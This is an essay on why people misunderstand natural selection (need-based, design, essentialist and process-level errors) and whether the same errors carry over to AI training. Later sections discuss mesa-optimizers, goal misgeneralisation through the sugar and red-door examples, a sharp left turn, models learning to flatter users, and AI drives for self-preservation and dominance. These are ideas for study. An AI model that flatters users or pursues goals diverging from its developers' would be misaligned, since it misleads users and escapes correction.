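- Humans will evolve to suit their surroundings when they need to.
- The little toe will shrink until it disappears, because it has no purpose.
- I am no different from my mother, and she is no different from hers.
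- Selection has stopped in rich countries, because nearly everybody there can survive.

A student who explains a trait by need overlooks whether the necessary variants exist. If the climate grew colder, people might need thicker hair, but the cold would not make mutations for thicker hair any more likely. If nobody in the population had such a mutation, the need would go unmet, and many species have died out in this position.

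The prediction about the toe contains two errors. First, using a body part less can weaken it during a person's life, but children do not inherit the change, because the cells that produce eggs and sperm are separate from the rest of the body's cells. Second, even if some people are born with smaller toes, selection will not make small toes more common unless those people leave more children, and the student gives no reason to expect that. Darwin made a similar mistake when he attributed the blindness of cave animals entirely to disuse, because he thought eyes could not harm an animal living in the dark. Biologists now have several explanations for the loss of such organs, and Gregory points out that none of them relies on disuse alone.

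The comparison with a mother and grandmother leaves out variation. Three people in one family may be much alike even though the population around them, which is what evolves, varies a great deal. Three generations is also a very short time. In the earlier example, the share of the type with a 10% advantage rose by less than one percentage point in a generation, which nobody would notice by looking at relatives.

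The student who thinks selection has stopped is confusing it with early death. Suppose everyone lives to old age, but people with a certain trait have 2.2 children on average and everyone else has 2.0. The ratio is 1.1, as in the earlier example. If children resemble their parents in this trait and 10% of people have it now, about 10.9% of the next generation will have it.

### Explaining a trait by its usefulness

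In *Teleological minds*, Kelemen (2011) traces many of these errors to the readiness to see purpose that she had found in young children. People notice that a trait is useful and assume it exists because it is useful. She sorts the resulting explanations into three types by how fully they specify a cause.

A *basic function-based* explanation gives only the benefit of a trait, for example that giraffes have long necks so that they can reach high food. A *basic need-based* explanation refers to a time when giraffes needed to reach high food, but does not explain how the need changed their necks. An *elaborated need-based* explanation adds a mechanism that resembles intentional action. In one version, giraffes stretched towards the leaves and their efforts changed their bodies. In another, Nature saw what they needed and gave it to them.

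Explanations of this sort appear in most of the studies Gregory tabulated. When Kampourakis and a colleague tested 100 Greek students aged 14 and 15, 53% explained adaptation as purposeful change to meet a need and only 2% explained it by natural selection. In Sweden, Pedersen and Halldén had 16 students write essays at age 13 and again at age 16. Thirteen gave teleological explanations the first time, and fourteen did after three more years of school.

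Counts like these show that people often mention usefulness, but not what they think lies behind it. Kelemen suspects that many hold the elaborated view without putting it into words. People seldom write "wants" or "intends" in a biology test, and they often answer in shorthand because they assume the reader will understand. To look for hidden beliefs, she and her colleagues gave 81 undergraduates a multiple-choice test on natural selection, and separately asked how far they agreed with statements about the world.

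On a scale from 0 to 100%, the students' average agreement that natural selection explains the origin of humans was 82%, yet they chose wrong answers to 43% of the test questions. Their average agreement was 59% with "I believe Earth is driven to preserve living things" and 73% with the statement that Nature is a powerful being. Students who agreed more strongly that the Earth is driven to preserve life tended to choose more wrong answers (a correlation of 0.45).

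A correlation of that size is respectable, but one measure still accounts for only about a fifth of the differences in the other. The correlation also doesn't show what causes what. Students who see the Earth as a protector may misunderstand selection for that reason, or students who know little biology may find both the statement and the wrong answers plausible. The word "driven" is also loose, so someone could agree with the statement because rainfall, plants and the atmosphere keep living things alive, without thinking that the Earth cares about them.

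Kelemen's main complaint is that students go straight from a trait's benefit to the trait itself and skip the many generations in between. She does not consider it an error to mention a trait's function if the speaker has selection in mind. She also describes a milder mistake that even people who understand selection can make, that of assuming every trait evolved for some benefit, although some traits are by-products of others.

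### The design stance

Kampourakis thinks that educators are wrong to blame students' mistakes on teleological thinking itself, as he admits he once did. He now separates two steps in a student's reasoning. The student first infers, correctly, that eagles have wings in order to fly. The student then infers how eagles came to have wings, and only this step can go wrong by assuming a plan or a need.

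This affects how teachers and researchers mark answers. Gregory advises readers to treat "so that" and "in order to" in accounts of adaptation as warning signs of mistaken thinking, but Kampourakis considers the phrases harmless in themselves.

Research in Israel by Tamir and Zohar, which Gregory includes in his table, gives this view some support. They interviewed 12 students in Grade 10 and 16 in Grade 12, and recorded separately whether the students accepted purpose wording and how they explained adaptations. Of the older students, 75% accepted the wording but only 16% gave wholly teleological explanations, so accepting the wording is not the same as making the mistake. However, another 67% gave partly teleological explanations, which means that few of them can have been using "in order to" as a biologist would. An earlier Israeli study by Jungwirth is even less encouraging, because most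 students took literally descriptions that gave organisms human-like intentions.

Kampourakis suggests that people come to see organisms as designed because they grow up surrounded by designed objects, and an animal's parts, like a machine's, have jobs to do. The resemblance is misleading. Nobody would build a large airliner with a small Cessna's wings, since it could not take off. Birds all have wings, but penguins use theirs to swim, and ostriches neither fly nor swim with theirs. A designer who wanted wings for flight would have no reason to give them to an ostrich, but an animal descended from winged ancestors may well have them.

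He also offers an argument meant to show students that design fails as an explanation. Sharks and dolphins both have streamlined bodies, and a student can explain this by saying that animals have the features they need to survive. But the student must then explain why only sharks have gills, although both animals live under water. Selection and ancestry can account for both the streamlining and the dolphins' lungs, because dolphins descend from land animals that breathed air.

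Kampourakis calls the design-based answers logically incompatible, which is too strong. A determined student could reply that gills meet the needs of sharks and lungs meet the needs of dolphins. His other example is harder to answer. In a documentary he saw, orcas separated a newborn grey whale from its mother and pushed it under until it drowned. Gills would have saved the calf, but its need to breathe under water did not give it any.

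Kampourakis and Kelemen disagree less than their titles suggest. Both accept purpose explanations based on selection and reject those based on plans or needs. The main difference is that Kampourakis counts an appeal to need as design, even when the student mentions no designer. He calls it internal design because the source is the organism's own needs or intentions. Intentions might reasonably count as design, but a need is only a lack of something. A student who writes that giraffes needed long necks may not be imagining a plan and may simply not know what happened next. Kelemen allows for this by putting basic need-based answers in a separate category. Kampourakis's broader category makes the design stance look more common than the evidence shows.

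He acknowledges that his proposal needs testing. If he is right, students who learn to attach the correct history to "in order to" should understand selection as well as students who learn to avoid the phrase. The surveys don't settle this, because most of them did not record what history the students had in mind.

### Species that change as one body

The third diagnosis starts from what students think a species is. Philosophers have pointed out that Darwin's predecessors and many of his contemporaries thought adaptation transformed the essence of a species, whereas Darwin explained adaptation by the spread of some variants within a population at the expense of others. Shtulman (2006), in *Qualitative differences between naïve and scientific theories of evolution*, drew on this point to ask whether students today think about evolution in the older way.

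Both theories can describe how the beetle population goes from mostly green to brown, but they differ on what happens in between. Halfway through, someone who believes in selection expects a mixture of green and brown beetles, while someone who believes that the species itself changes expects the beetles to be much the same muddy colour, with each generation a little browner than the last.

Shtulman tested 29 high school students and 13 undergraduates in Massachusetts. According to Gregory, their understanding of variation was correct in 22% of cases, transformationist in 47% (they treated the species as changing as a whole) and ambiguous in the rest. They did better on inheritance (42% correct) and adaptation (49%). The Psychologist notes parallels between their wrong ideas and the theories of Lamarck, Cope and Haeckel, which most biologists have since abandoned.

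These percentages are rough because there were only 42 participants. A larger worry is that a student might expect every beetle to turn brown because all of them needed to hide. Kelemen makes this connection too. If need causes change, and every animal has the need, then every animal should change and variation is irrelevant. On that account, students neglect variation because they think in terms of need, and the neglect is not a separate problem.

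Some older studies in Gregory's table suggest that essentialism can be separate from purpose bias. Halldén asked 23 Swedish students to write about evolution, and only five explained it by variation within a species. Most wrote about the elimination of whole species. In interviews with 52 British schoolboys, Deadman and Kelly likewise found that the boys generally mentioned differences in survival only to explain why species die out. These students understood that some living things survive and others do not, and that this matters, but they applied the idea to whole species, as if the members of each were all alike. They could make that mistake without appealing to need or design, and essentialism explains it very well.

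### A process without a leading event

The psychologist Michelene Chi attributes the problem to students mistaking what kind of process natural selection is. As Kelemen describes Chi's view, students think adaptation happens to each individual during its life, when it actually happens to populations over generations. Chi calls such a process emergent, meaning that its overall pattern results from many separate events, none of which is directed at producing it.

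Dye spreading through water is a simple case. Suppose 100 molecules of dye start in the left half of a tank, and each second every molecule has a 10% chance of crossing to the other half, whichever half it is in. After one second, about 10 have crossed to the right. In the next second, about 9 more cross to the right and 1 crosses back, which leaves 82 on the left and 18 on the right. Eventually each half holds about 50. More molecules move right at first only because more of them start on the left, not because any molecule prefers clear water.

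Someone who thinks of the dye as a single thing flowing into the clear water will want to know what is pushing it. Similarly, someone who thinks of the beetle population as a single thing that turned brown will look for whatever turned it brown, and may settle on a need, an effort or Mother Nature. On Chi's account, people add a purpose only at this later step, to fill a causal role that does not exist. The population becomes browner through the combined effect of separate events, such as a bird eating one beetle on Tuesday and another beetle laying eggs on Wednesday.

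The best evidence that essentialism is not the only obstacle comes from studies that scored separate parts of the theory. In the Michigan test, Bishop and Anderson found that 16–31% of students understood the role of variation, but only 0–17% understood that evolution changes the proportion of individuals with a trait. Demastes and colleagues found a similar gap among 192 students in Louisiana (11–17% and 6–7%). Both studies are in Gregory's table. Apparently some students get past essentialism, in that they know individuals differ and that the differences matter, but still do not see how a population can change when its members don't.

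The gap is not very large, and it could have arisen because one question was harder than the other. Shtulman's results also suggest the opposite, since his participants found variation harder than adaptation. *Prevalence of Teleological and Lamarckian Misconceptions of Natural Selection Among College Students* lists how change occurs in a population among the four hardest topics for a much larger group, 1,192 students on an introductory biology course. But the origin and heritability of variation are also among the four, so this result fits both diagnoses about equally well.

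Chi's account predicts that people who misunderstand selection should have similar trouble with the spread of dye in water, where there is no useful trait, designer or species. Gregory's general observation that people also hold wrong ideas about subjects such as the motion of ordinary objects does not support this prediction, because a thrown ball is a single object and its path does not emerge from events in a population. To test Chi's account, researchers would have to compare the same people's answers about selection and other emergent processes, and check that general ability in science did not explain any similarity.

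### Evidence that could separate the diagnoses

Most wrong answers fit more than one of these accounts. "The beetles turned brown because they needed to hide" mentions a need, implies something like design, treats the beetles as a uniform group and describes a single event. To tell the accounts apart, researchers need questions for which the accounts predict different answers.

| Diagnosis | Basic error | What only this diagnosis predicts |
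|---|---|---|
| Need or benefit | Treating usefulness as a cause | More errors about useful traits than about neutral or harmful ones |
| Design stance | Assuming a plan, or a need that acts like one | Purpose wording does no harm once a student knows the right history |
| Essentialism | Treating members of a species as alike | Errors about variation even when a trait is of no use |
| Kind of process | Looking for one directed event | The same errors about dye, heat and other processes without purposes or species |

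Gregory reports that 22% of Shtulman's participants wrongly compared adaptation to growth, 16% to a force and 13% to an intention, so only about a quarter of the wrong answers involved anything like a mind. An embryo grows into an adult without planning to, and someone who thinks species develop in the same way doesn't need to believe in a designer. This counts against a strict version of the view that people misunderstand natural selection because they assume design. Kelemen could reply that people conceal intentional ideas in a biology test, and her study of 81 undergraduates gives that reply some support. But if researchers can always attribute an answer to a hidden belief in design, no answer could show that the belief is absent.

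Answers about useless organs are hard to interpret. Gregory observes that many students who avoid talk of purpose and intention still explain change by use and disuse. This seems to favour the other diagnoses over need, since no animal needs to lose its eyes. However, the student who expected the little toe to disappear gave its lack of purpose as the reason. Someone can believe that usefulness explains both why parts appear and why they vanish. A neutral difference, such as two shades of shell that birds see equally well, would make a better test. If one shade became common by chance, a student who thinks in terms of benefit should invent an advantage for it, whereas an essentialist should expect every shell to change.

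Researchers have also begun to look for more than one tendency in the same students. Kampourakis and colleagues found considerable persistence of both teleological and essentialist misconceptions among 93 first-year biology undergraduates (*Novice Biology Students’ Teleological and Essentialist Misconceptions*, University of Geneva, 2018). *Implicit associations of teleology and essentialism concepts with genetics concepts* examined both tendencies in secondary school students, but in connection with genetics rather than selection. Finding both in one group shows that neither tendency explains all the errors, but it does not show which one causes a given student's mistake about evolution. To show that, a study would have to measure each tendency separately and test which better predicts errors about selection when the other is held constant.

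The tendencies may act together. *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology* describes how intuitive ideas combine into hybrids that have their own strong appeal. For example, the belief that evolution strives towards perfection combines the assumption that every trait is useful with the belief that species transform as wholes. Correcting one idea in a hybrid could leave the rest in place.

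Researchers also disagree about whether students hold a stable theory that could be diagnosed. Many assume that students bring a fairly stable set of beliefs to the classroom, which teaching must replace. Others, whom Gregory describes as a minority, think that people make up an explanation when asked, from whatever everyday experience seems relevant. Their view fits the finding that answers may change with the type of organism in question. It also fits the finding that Greek students' use of natural selection ranged from 2% to 40% depending on how much the question told them, since a stable belief should not vary so much. If the minority is right, a student could reason about need when asked about giraffes and about the elimination of whole species when asked about dinosaurs, and each diagnosis would be correct some of the time.

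On present evidence, need-based answers are the best documented, and essentialism best explains why some students understand survival but apply it only to whole species. Chi's account explains why knowing about variation is not always enough, but its boldest prediction concerns subjects outside biology, which these surveys did not cover. Kampourakis's point about wording holds whichever of the other accounts is right, because a researcher who counts every "in order to" as a mistake will overestimate how many people make one.

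None of the four explains every misunderstanding. In two of the studies that Gregory lists, students took "fitness" to mean physical condition, whereas biologists use it to mean reproductive success. The phrase "survival of the fittest", which Darwin borrowed from Herbert Spencer, encourages that reading, and probably also the belief that selection stops when medicine keeps people alive. A student can make both mistakes by taking biologists' words in their ordinary sense, without seeing purpose anywhere in nature.

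## The case that the same mistakes will be made about training

Few people have studied machine training, but most people who use a chatbot could suggest a reason why it is polite. If general habits of thought lead people to misunderstand natural selection, the same habits will probably lead them to explain the chatbot wrongly in similar ways. The argument has four steps:

1. Training resembles natural selection. Both repeatedly favour whatever scored well, neither looks ahead, and both can produce things that seem made for a purpose.
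2. People handle natural selection badly unless they can find an agent, such as Mother Nature or a giraffe that tries to grow.
3. The features of selection that confuse people are also features of training. The results are useful, each change is small, and no single event produces the whole.
4. People will therefore either invent an agent to explain what a trained system does, or miss the optimization that produced it.

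People can misunderstand selection without imagining that anyone is in charge. More of Shtulman's participants compared adaptation to growth than to an intention, so the claim that people need an agent goes slightly beyond the evidence. It is safer to say that they look for one familiar cause, which may be an agent, a need or a process such as growth. If so, we would expect some people to think that a chatbot learned its manners by maturing, as a child does.

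The argument depends most on the claim that training shares the features that make natural selection confusing, and the four diagnoses disagree about what those features are. The design stance should apply easily to training, because a chatbot looks more like a designed object than a giraffe does, and people did design parts of it. Essentialism should apply less well, because training usually adjusts one model, so there is no population whose variation people could overlook.

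People who look for an agent will also find one sooner in training than in natural selection, because a company built the chatbot, and the chatbot writes "I" and gives reasons for its answers. Mistakes about training may therefore be more common than mistakes about selection, although some of the wrong answers are partly true because a chatbot does have a maker.

### Four errors to expect

The table lists four errors that the argument predicts, with the diagnosis that each follows from.

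| Error | About a chatbot | About evolution | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | "It became polite because it had to please users." | "Giraffes grew long necks because they had to reach the leaves." | Need or benefit |
| A designer of every detail | "Someone wrote that rule." | "Nature made the beetles brown to hide them." | Design stance |
| The training objective placed inside the product | "It wants reward." | "Rabbits mate because they want to pass on their genes." | Design stance, with a further step |
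| Dismissal | "It is only statistics, so it can have no aims." | "Evolution is only chance, so it cannot have made an eye." | Kind of process |

Suppose people rate a model's answers and tend to score polite ones higher. If the model answers some messages politely and others curtly, training makes polite answers more likely. The explanation by need is wrong because users' needs affect the model only if they affect the scores. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) described a similar mistake about evolution in *An Alien God*. He suspects that many people know that "helpful" genes spread but do not ask whom the genes help. A gene for a better rattle spreads only if the rattle leads to more copies of that gene, but the biologist George Williams had remarked that many non-biologists think rattlesnakes grow rattles for people's benefit. Training likewise makes a habit more common if it raises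 the score, whoever it helps. If raters like flattery, the model will tend to flatter users, including those who need to be told that their business plan will fail.

Essentialism may contribute to this error. The different answers that one model might give to the same message roughly correspond to variation in a population. Someone who thinks the model has a single fixed way of answering will miss that the model had to produce a polite answer before training could make such answers more common. As with eagles and their wings, though, "it is polite in order to please users" is a fair summary if the speaker means that polite answers pleased the raters and became more common as a result.

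People who say that someone wrote the rule are treating the chatbot like other software. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue against this in "Grown, Not Crafted", a chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *Resources for Chapter 2*, a page on the book's website, AIs run as code on computers but are unlike handcrafted software, and they violate people's usual assumptions about inventions. A programmer can look for the line that causes a fault in a handcrafted program, but there is no such line behind a chatbot's politeness.

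The statement can still be partly true, since the company may have trained the model on a written guideline to be polite. The speaker's only mistake is assuming that the guideline works like a line of code, so that a rude answer must mean somebody changed the rule or forgot to write it.

People who say a trained model "wants reward" are treating a quantity used in training as a goal inside the model. Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) illustrates this kind of mistake with a screwdriver. Its designer meant it to turn screws, but that purpose existed in the designer's mind. Someone who thought the purpose was part of the screwdriver might be surprised that a Phillips screwdriver doesn't reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw.

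*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a system's "purpose", which is what training shaped it to do, from its "goal", which is what the system itself pursues, if anything. Every AI system has a purpose in this sense, but whether it also has a goal depends on how it works inside. People who take the design stance can correctly identify a chatbot's purpose, but they may then assume that the chatbot has adopted this purpose as its goal. Specialists disagree about whether some trained systems come to pursue reward. A particular model may do so, but this does not follow from the use of reward in its training.

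Dismissal rests partly on the idea that a process without a plan cannot produce anything impressive. Yudkowsky replies that evolution selects non-randomly among random mutations. He says that theologians who argued for a creator were nearer the truth than people who thought mice arose spontaneously from straw and dirty shirts, because the theologians saw that the design needed an explanation. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges describes a common creationist argument that overlooks selection. Creationists count the possible forms of, say, a protein, note that only a tiny fraction of them work, and conclude that nothing could find a working one at random. Gyges adds that people sometimes argue the same way about computers and AI.

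Counting the possibilities leaves out the effect of feedback on partial progress. A lock with ten dials of ten digits each has ten billion combinations, and trying them all at one a second would take more than three centuries. If each dial clicked when it reached the right digit, a hundred tries would always be enough. Natural selection and training get feedback more like the clicks, though much noisier, because a partial improvement can score better.

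The other idea in dismissal is that a process without aims cannot produce something with aims. The evidence on evolution gives little reason to predict this mistake, since hardly anyone denies that hawks have goals. Chi's account predicts that people who cannot find a leading event will supply a purpose instead, but people who make this mistake respond to the same difficulty by denying that there could be any purpose. Dismissal is therefore the least secure of the four predictions.

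### Evolution as a model for AI

Yudkowsky, Soares and Hubinger's group use evolution mainly to predict what AI systems will do, rather than what people will think of them. They ask how a process without foresight could produce something with goals, and why those goals might differ from what the process favoured.

Yudkowsky uses the human eye to illustrate evolution's lack of foresight. Its light-sensitive cells sit behind the nerves that serve them, which causes a blind spot. An engineer could turn the cells round and rewire the nerves at the same time. But a mutation that only turned the cells round would leave the animal blind, so selection would remove it, even if rewiring the nerves later would have produced a better eye.

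Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar limit in training. Gradient descent adjusts each of a model's numbers to improve the score, given the current values of the others. If a part of the model is useful only in combination with several others, training may not strengthen it until those others have developed. They suggest that this could make simple goals easier to learn than the intended one, because a model pursuing the intended goal might need extra machinery to represent how its everyday aims contribute to that goal.

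*Risks from Learned Optimization* uses the term *mesa-optimizer* for a trained network that itself searches through possible plans for ones that score well on an internal objective. It illustrates the idea with evolution. Plants mostly carry out routines that selection has built in, but human brains also work out new ways of reaching goals. The blog post *Willpower, Human and Machine* gives an everyday example. Evolution gave the writer hunger, and he worked out for himself that he could satisfy it by opening the fridge and eating a slice of Swiss cheese.

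### The taste for sugar

The best-known example in this literature is also about hunger. Yudkowsky explained it in 2007, and he and Soares used it in their book's argument.

Calories were scarce for early humans, so those who enjoyed sugar and fat, and therefore ate more of them, tended to survive and have more children. Over many generations, the genes behind this enjoyment spread. Selection favoured people according to how many descendants they left, but it resulted in people with a liking for certain foods rather than a concern for the number of their descendants.

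The link between food and descendants is long and hard to see. Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) gives the example of a person who eats sugary food in the autumn, stores it as fat, survives the winter, mates in the spring and has a child in the summer. To eat for the sake of the child, the person would have to understand the whole sequence, and nobody had an explicit idea of genetic fitness before the twentieth century. It is much easier to learn that apples taste good and that there are more on the tree. Yudkowsky describes this as reinforcement learning, with pleasure as the reward. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the things that already gave them pleasure.

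Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about pain. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. A child who feels pain and dislikes it needs much less thought to avoid stubbing a toe.

The liking for sugar led people to eat well when sweet food meant fruit. It is a poor guide now that shops sell chocolate and ice cream, which can harm health if eaten in excess. The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* points out that if taste buds worked towards reproduction, someone short of vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and lose interest in cheeseburgers. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, quoted there, concluded that organisms carry out inherited adaptations and do not aim at fitness itself.

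A maze example from Hubinger and colleagues shows how the same thing could happen in training. A system earns a reward for reaching a door, and every door in training happens to be red. Redness here corresponds to sweetness, and the door to nourishment. After 1,000 such mazes, a system that heads for doors and one that heads for red things could both have perfect scores, so the scores wouldn't distinguish them. The difference would appear only in a maze with a blue door and a red object that isn't a door.

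Soares drew the lesson for AI in an interview with the podcast Clearer Thinking. He said that what people pursued in the ancestral environment differed only slightly from what was good for them, but the difference grew large when people invented Oreos and Doritos. He expects that an AI that is helpful today will probably not stay helpful, for the same kind of reason. According to *Resources for Chapter 4*, the book's fourth chapter addresses why an AI trained to be helpful would end up wanting the "wrong" things.

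The book also claims that such wants are hard to predict. As *And it was surprisingly good* retells the argument, aliens who studied human evolution could work out that people would crave fat, sugar and salt, but they would not predict ice cream. Bear fat with honey and salt flakes would fit their prediction just as well. In a January 2026 comment on *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Falk Lieder answered that a liking for ice cream or the sweetener sucralose was a predictable result of selection under constraints, since the body has mechanisms for detecting useful subgoals. Both claims can be right, because they concern different levels of detail. An alien who knew that the tongue detects sweetness and not energy could have foreseen that people would enjoy some calorie-free sweetener. To predict ice cream, the alien would also have needed to foresee cows, sugar plantations and freezers.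 Developers may need only the general kind of prediction to avoid the worst surprises, but to make it they would have to know what their model detects.

The taste for sugar shows that a creature's goals can differ from what selection favoured. This counts against concluding from training alone that "it wants reward", but it cannot show how often training produces such a mismatch. Hubinger and colleagues call evolution an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they do not expect the comparison to survive intense scrutiny. Critics have found differences in mechanism. According to a summary of *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, for example, evolution could not penalise a liking for ice cream before ice cream existed, whereas developers can penalise behaviour they don't want.

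### Two claims that are easily confused

The comparison with the taste for sugar is about whether training resembles selection, which is a claim about machines. Even if the comparison holds, it provides no evidence for the psychological claim that people will misunderstand training in the same way they misunderstand selection.

People could make the same mistakes about training as about natural selection whether or not the two processes are alike. Many people have taught a dog to sit by rewarding it, and they may find reinforcement learning easier to grasp than the spread of a gene, even if training closely resembles selection. But a person who has only seen that a chatbot is polite and useful may not think about the mechanism at all, and could make the same mistakes even if training differs from selection in every respect that matters to an engineer. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy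 for gradient* suggests that training is more like breeding than like natural selection, which is an objection to the claim that the processes are alike but not necessarily to the claim that people will misunderstand them in the same way.

Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* examines Dan Hendrycks's separate argument that AI systems will themselves evolve by natural selection and acquire drives for self-preservation and dominance. His argument concerns which systems spread and which disappear, and does not depend on how gradient descent changes a single model or how well people understand that process.

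Writers who compare evolution with AI say little about psychology, and they base what they do say on informal observation. Yudkowsky imagines an "Evolution Fairy" who picks genes that seem like a good idea, and suspects that many people reason as if she existed even though they would deny it. *Evolution as alien god*, a page on the website LessWrong, also says that people can repeat that evolution has no mind and still picture a helpful spirit improving each species. Neither source offers data to support its claim. The classroom studies of evolution tested what students believe about living things, so they do not show that people make the same errors about chatbots.

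Hubinger's group worried that specialists would make a related mistake. Earlier writers had called learned optimizers "optimization daemons", and the group replaced the term with "mesa-optimizers" partly because the old one made the systems sound too human. The group also warned readers not to picture a mesa-optimizer as a small agent inside the network. These precautions suggest that technical readers can make such mistakes too, though they don't show how often.

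If people do carry their mistakes over, the sugar example may mislead many of the readers whom Yudkowsky and Soares hope to persuade. Someone who thinks that evolution wanted people to eat well will read it as a plan that went wrong, and may conclude that training wants the AI to be helpful and that the AI rebels. This is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares warn about, but it adds an intention to training and leaves out the optimization.

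The carry-over argument is also too easy to confirm as it stands. It predicts that people will either see an agent that isn't there or overlook a real optimizer, and almost any mistake about AI would fit one of those descriptions. Some of the mistakes may have a simpler source. People have used software for decades, and programmers wrote the rules for most of it by hand. "Someone wrote that rule" may therefore be a reasonable guess about AI, unrelated to how the speaker thinks about natural selection.

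Researchers could test this by asking the same people how a population of beetles came to be brown and how a chatbot came to be polite. They would also need to control for general ability in science, as in a test of Chi's account. If thinking in terms of need carries over to training, people who say that the beetles needed to hide should also tend to say that the chatbot needed to please its users. They should make this mistake more often about politeness than about a habit that helps nobody, such as overusing a word. If the mistakes instead come from experience with ordinary software, biologists who understand selection should be about as likely as anyone else to say that a programmer wrote a rule making the chatbot polite.

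## The case that training is a different kind of process

Unlike natural selection, machine training has designers. Developers write the code, choose the training objective, select the data, test the resulting models and discard the ones they don't want. The design stance, which Kampourakis blames for mistakes about organisms, is therefore partly correct for chatbots. Optimists about AI, as Boudry and Friederich describe them, go further. They think aliens that evolved might well be selfish and hungry for power, but that the analogy does not extend to AI, because people make it.

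If training differs this much from selection, people should also make different mistakes about it. Someone who says that Nature gave giraffes long necks has invented a designer. Chatbots do have designers, so someone who says that a company made its chatbot polite goes wrong only in overestimating how much the company controls. If the chatbot gives the wrong year for a battle, this person may suppose that somebody typed it in, or that the company wants to mislead people about history.

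Developers have a good deal of control, but most of it is indirect. Suppose testers find that a model apologises too often. The developers can give needless apologies a lower score and train the model further, or go back to an earlier version. But the extra training may also make the model less likely to admit real mistakes.

### How the mechanisms differ

The table compares natural selection with the training of a language model. It also includes an animal's learning during its life, which some critics of the evolution analogy consider a closer match to training. "Weights" are the model's adjustable numbers.

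| Feature | Natural selection | Learning during a life | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Shares of gene variants in a population | Connections in one brain | Weights, usually in one model |
| Source of the changes | Random mutation, then unequal reproduction | Experience, including pleasure and pain | A slope computed for each weight |
| Who set it up | Nobody | Nobody, since the genes behind it evolved | Developers |
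| What the result holds | Instructions for building an animal that can learn | What the animal has learned | What the model has learned |
| Imitation of people | None | A great deal, in humans | The first stage imitates human text |

Mutations are random, whereas gradient descent computes which way to change each weight. If someone changed a billion weights at random, about half of the changes would go in the wrong direction. Natural selection also needs individuals that differ from one another, but gradient descent can train a single model.

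According to *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, Yudkowsky's argument depends on matching an organism's genes with a network's weights, because selection adjusts the genes and gradient descent adjusts the weights. But genes do not contain what an animal learns. A squirrel's genes help build a brain that can remember where it buried its nuts, but the squirrel has to learn the locations itself. A model's weights store what the model has learned, which is the equivalent of those locations.

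Steven Byrnes therefore matches the parts differently in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. His example is a program that learns to play Pac-Man. The engineers' code corresponds to the human genome, training corresponds to learning within a lifetime, and the trained player corresponds to an adult who thinks and acts. Evolution has no counterpart in this version because the engineers have taken over its role, and Byrnes calls this "intelligent design, not evolution".

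Byrnes expects engineers to keep that role. In his view, automated search is best at producing programs that need little computing power but are too complicated for a person to write, such as those that label photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, but they work by a few simple principles that people can understand and write down. He was predicting how people would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities like a human's. Even if that prediction is wrong, his comparison could still be the better one for today's chatbots.

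His comparison has a weakness, though. A chatbot that meets an invented word can use it correctly for the rest of the conversation without any change to its weights. The weights must therefore hold some ability to learn, which makes them a little like genes. Byrnes accepts that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learns in a limited sense, but doubts that this kind of learning would be enough for general intelligence.

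A language model first learns by imitating what people wrote, and natural selection has no counterpart to this. Giraffes did not get long necks by copying longer-necked animals. Some of a model's politeness may come from the writing of polite people, before any rater has scored an answer. Children also pick up manners from those around them, so a person who says that a chatbot learned to be polite "like a child" may be partly right, if they are thinking of copying rather than growing up.

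### Pope's objection and the replies to it

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, uses the difference between genes and learning to argue against the forecast of a "sharp left turn", a moment when AI systems suddenly become far more capable and the methods for keeping them safe stop working. People who expect it often point to human history, in which civilisation developed in a tiny fraction of the time evolution took to produce the human brain.

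Pope argues that the human leap had a cause that is missing from AI training. He supposes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Selection adjusts the genes once in that time. In other animals, he says, everything a generation has learned is then lost when it dies. Humans began to pass some of it on through culture, so learning accumulated from one generation to the next.

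To get a leap for the same reason, developers would have to create a learner inside the training process, give it billions of times more optimization than the process around it, let it run without supervision, and keep deleting what it learned. Pope thinks no sensible developer would do this, because it would waste almost all of the computing power. He still considers a rapid advance possible in other ways, such as through AI systems that contribute to AI research.

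Pope's essay won first prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, which prompted the researcher Jan Kulveit to reply. His *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* argues that part of the essay is misleading about evolutionary history. A commenter on Pope's post objects that animals also pass things on without changing their genes. Some birds teach their young to find food, and beavers leave dams to theirs. If so, the ability to pass on learning cannot by itself explain why humans leapt ahead of other animals. But this objection does little to weaken Byrnes's comparison, because a bird that learns from its parents still has genes that specify a learner.

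Another commenter looks for a process like evolution outside the individual training run, in the AI industry as a whole. Companies copy the training methods that do best on standard tests, and investors fund the companies that use them. This competition between methods is slow compared with a training run, which makes an enormous number of adjustments to a model. Because the people who copy a method have foresight, the process is more like breeding than natural selection. However, nobody directs the industry as a whole, and some companies may train models with few safety checks.

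Pope also rejects the lesson that Yudkowsky and Soares draw from the taste for sugar. They say that evolution trained people on fruit, and people then encountered ice cream. Pope replies that each human learns afresh in the world they are born into, so ancestral and modern humans are like two separate training runs, and it is no surprise that they want different things. This is convincing for a preference that a child acquires by eating ice cream, but less so for the liking for sweetness itself, which babies are born with and which selection shaped when sweet food meant fruit. Genes carried that liking from the old environment into the new one. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a company that wrote a reward for one task, then used it unchanged to train a new model in a setting where the reward no longer matched what the company wanted.

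### An equation that selection and training share

The differences in the table might suggest that selection and training have little in common beyond repetition. Mathematicians have found a closer connection. When the generations are short and the differences in fitness are small, the earlier formula for one generation of selection leads to the replicator equation:

dp/dt = p × (r − mean r)

Here p is the share of one type, r is its fitness, mean r is the average fitness of the population, and dp/dt is the rate at which p changes. A type that is fitter than average spreads, and it spreads faster when more of it already exists to reproduce.

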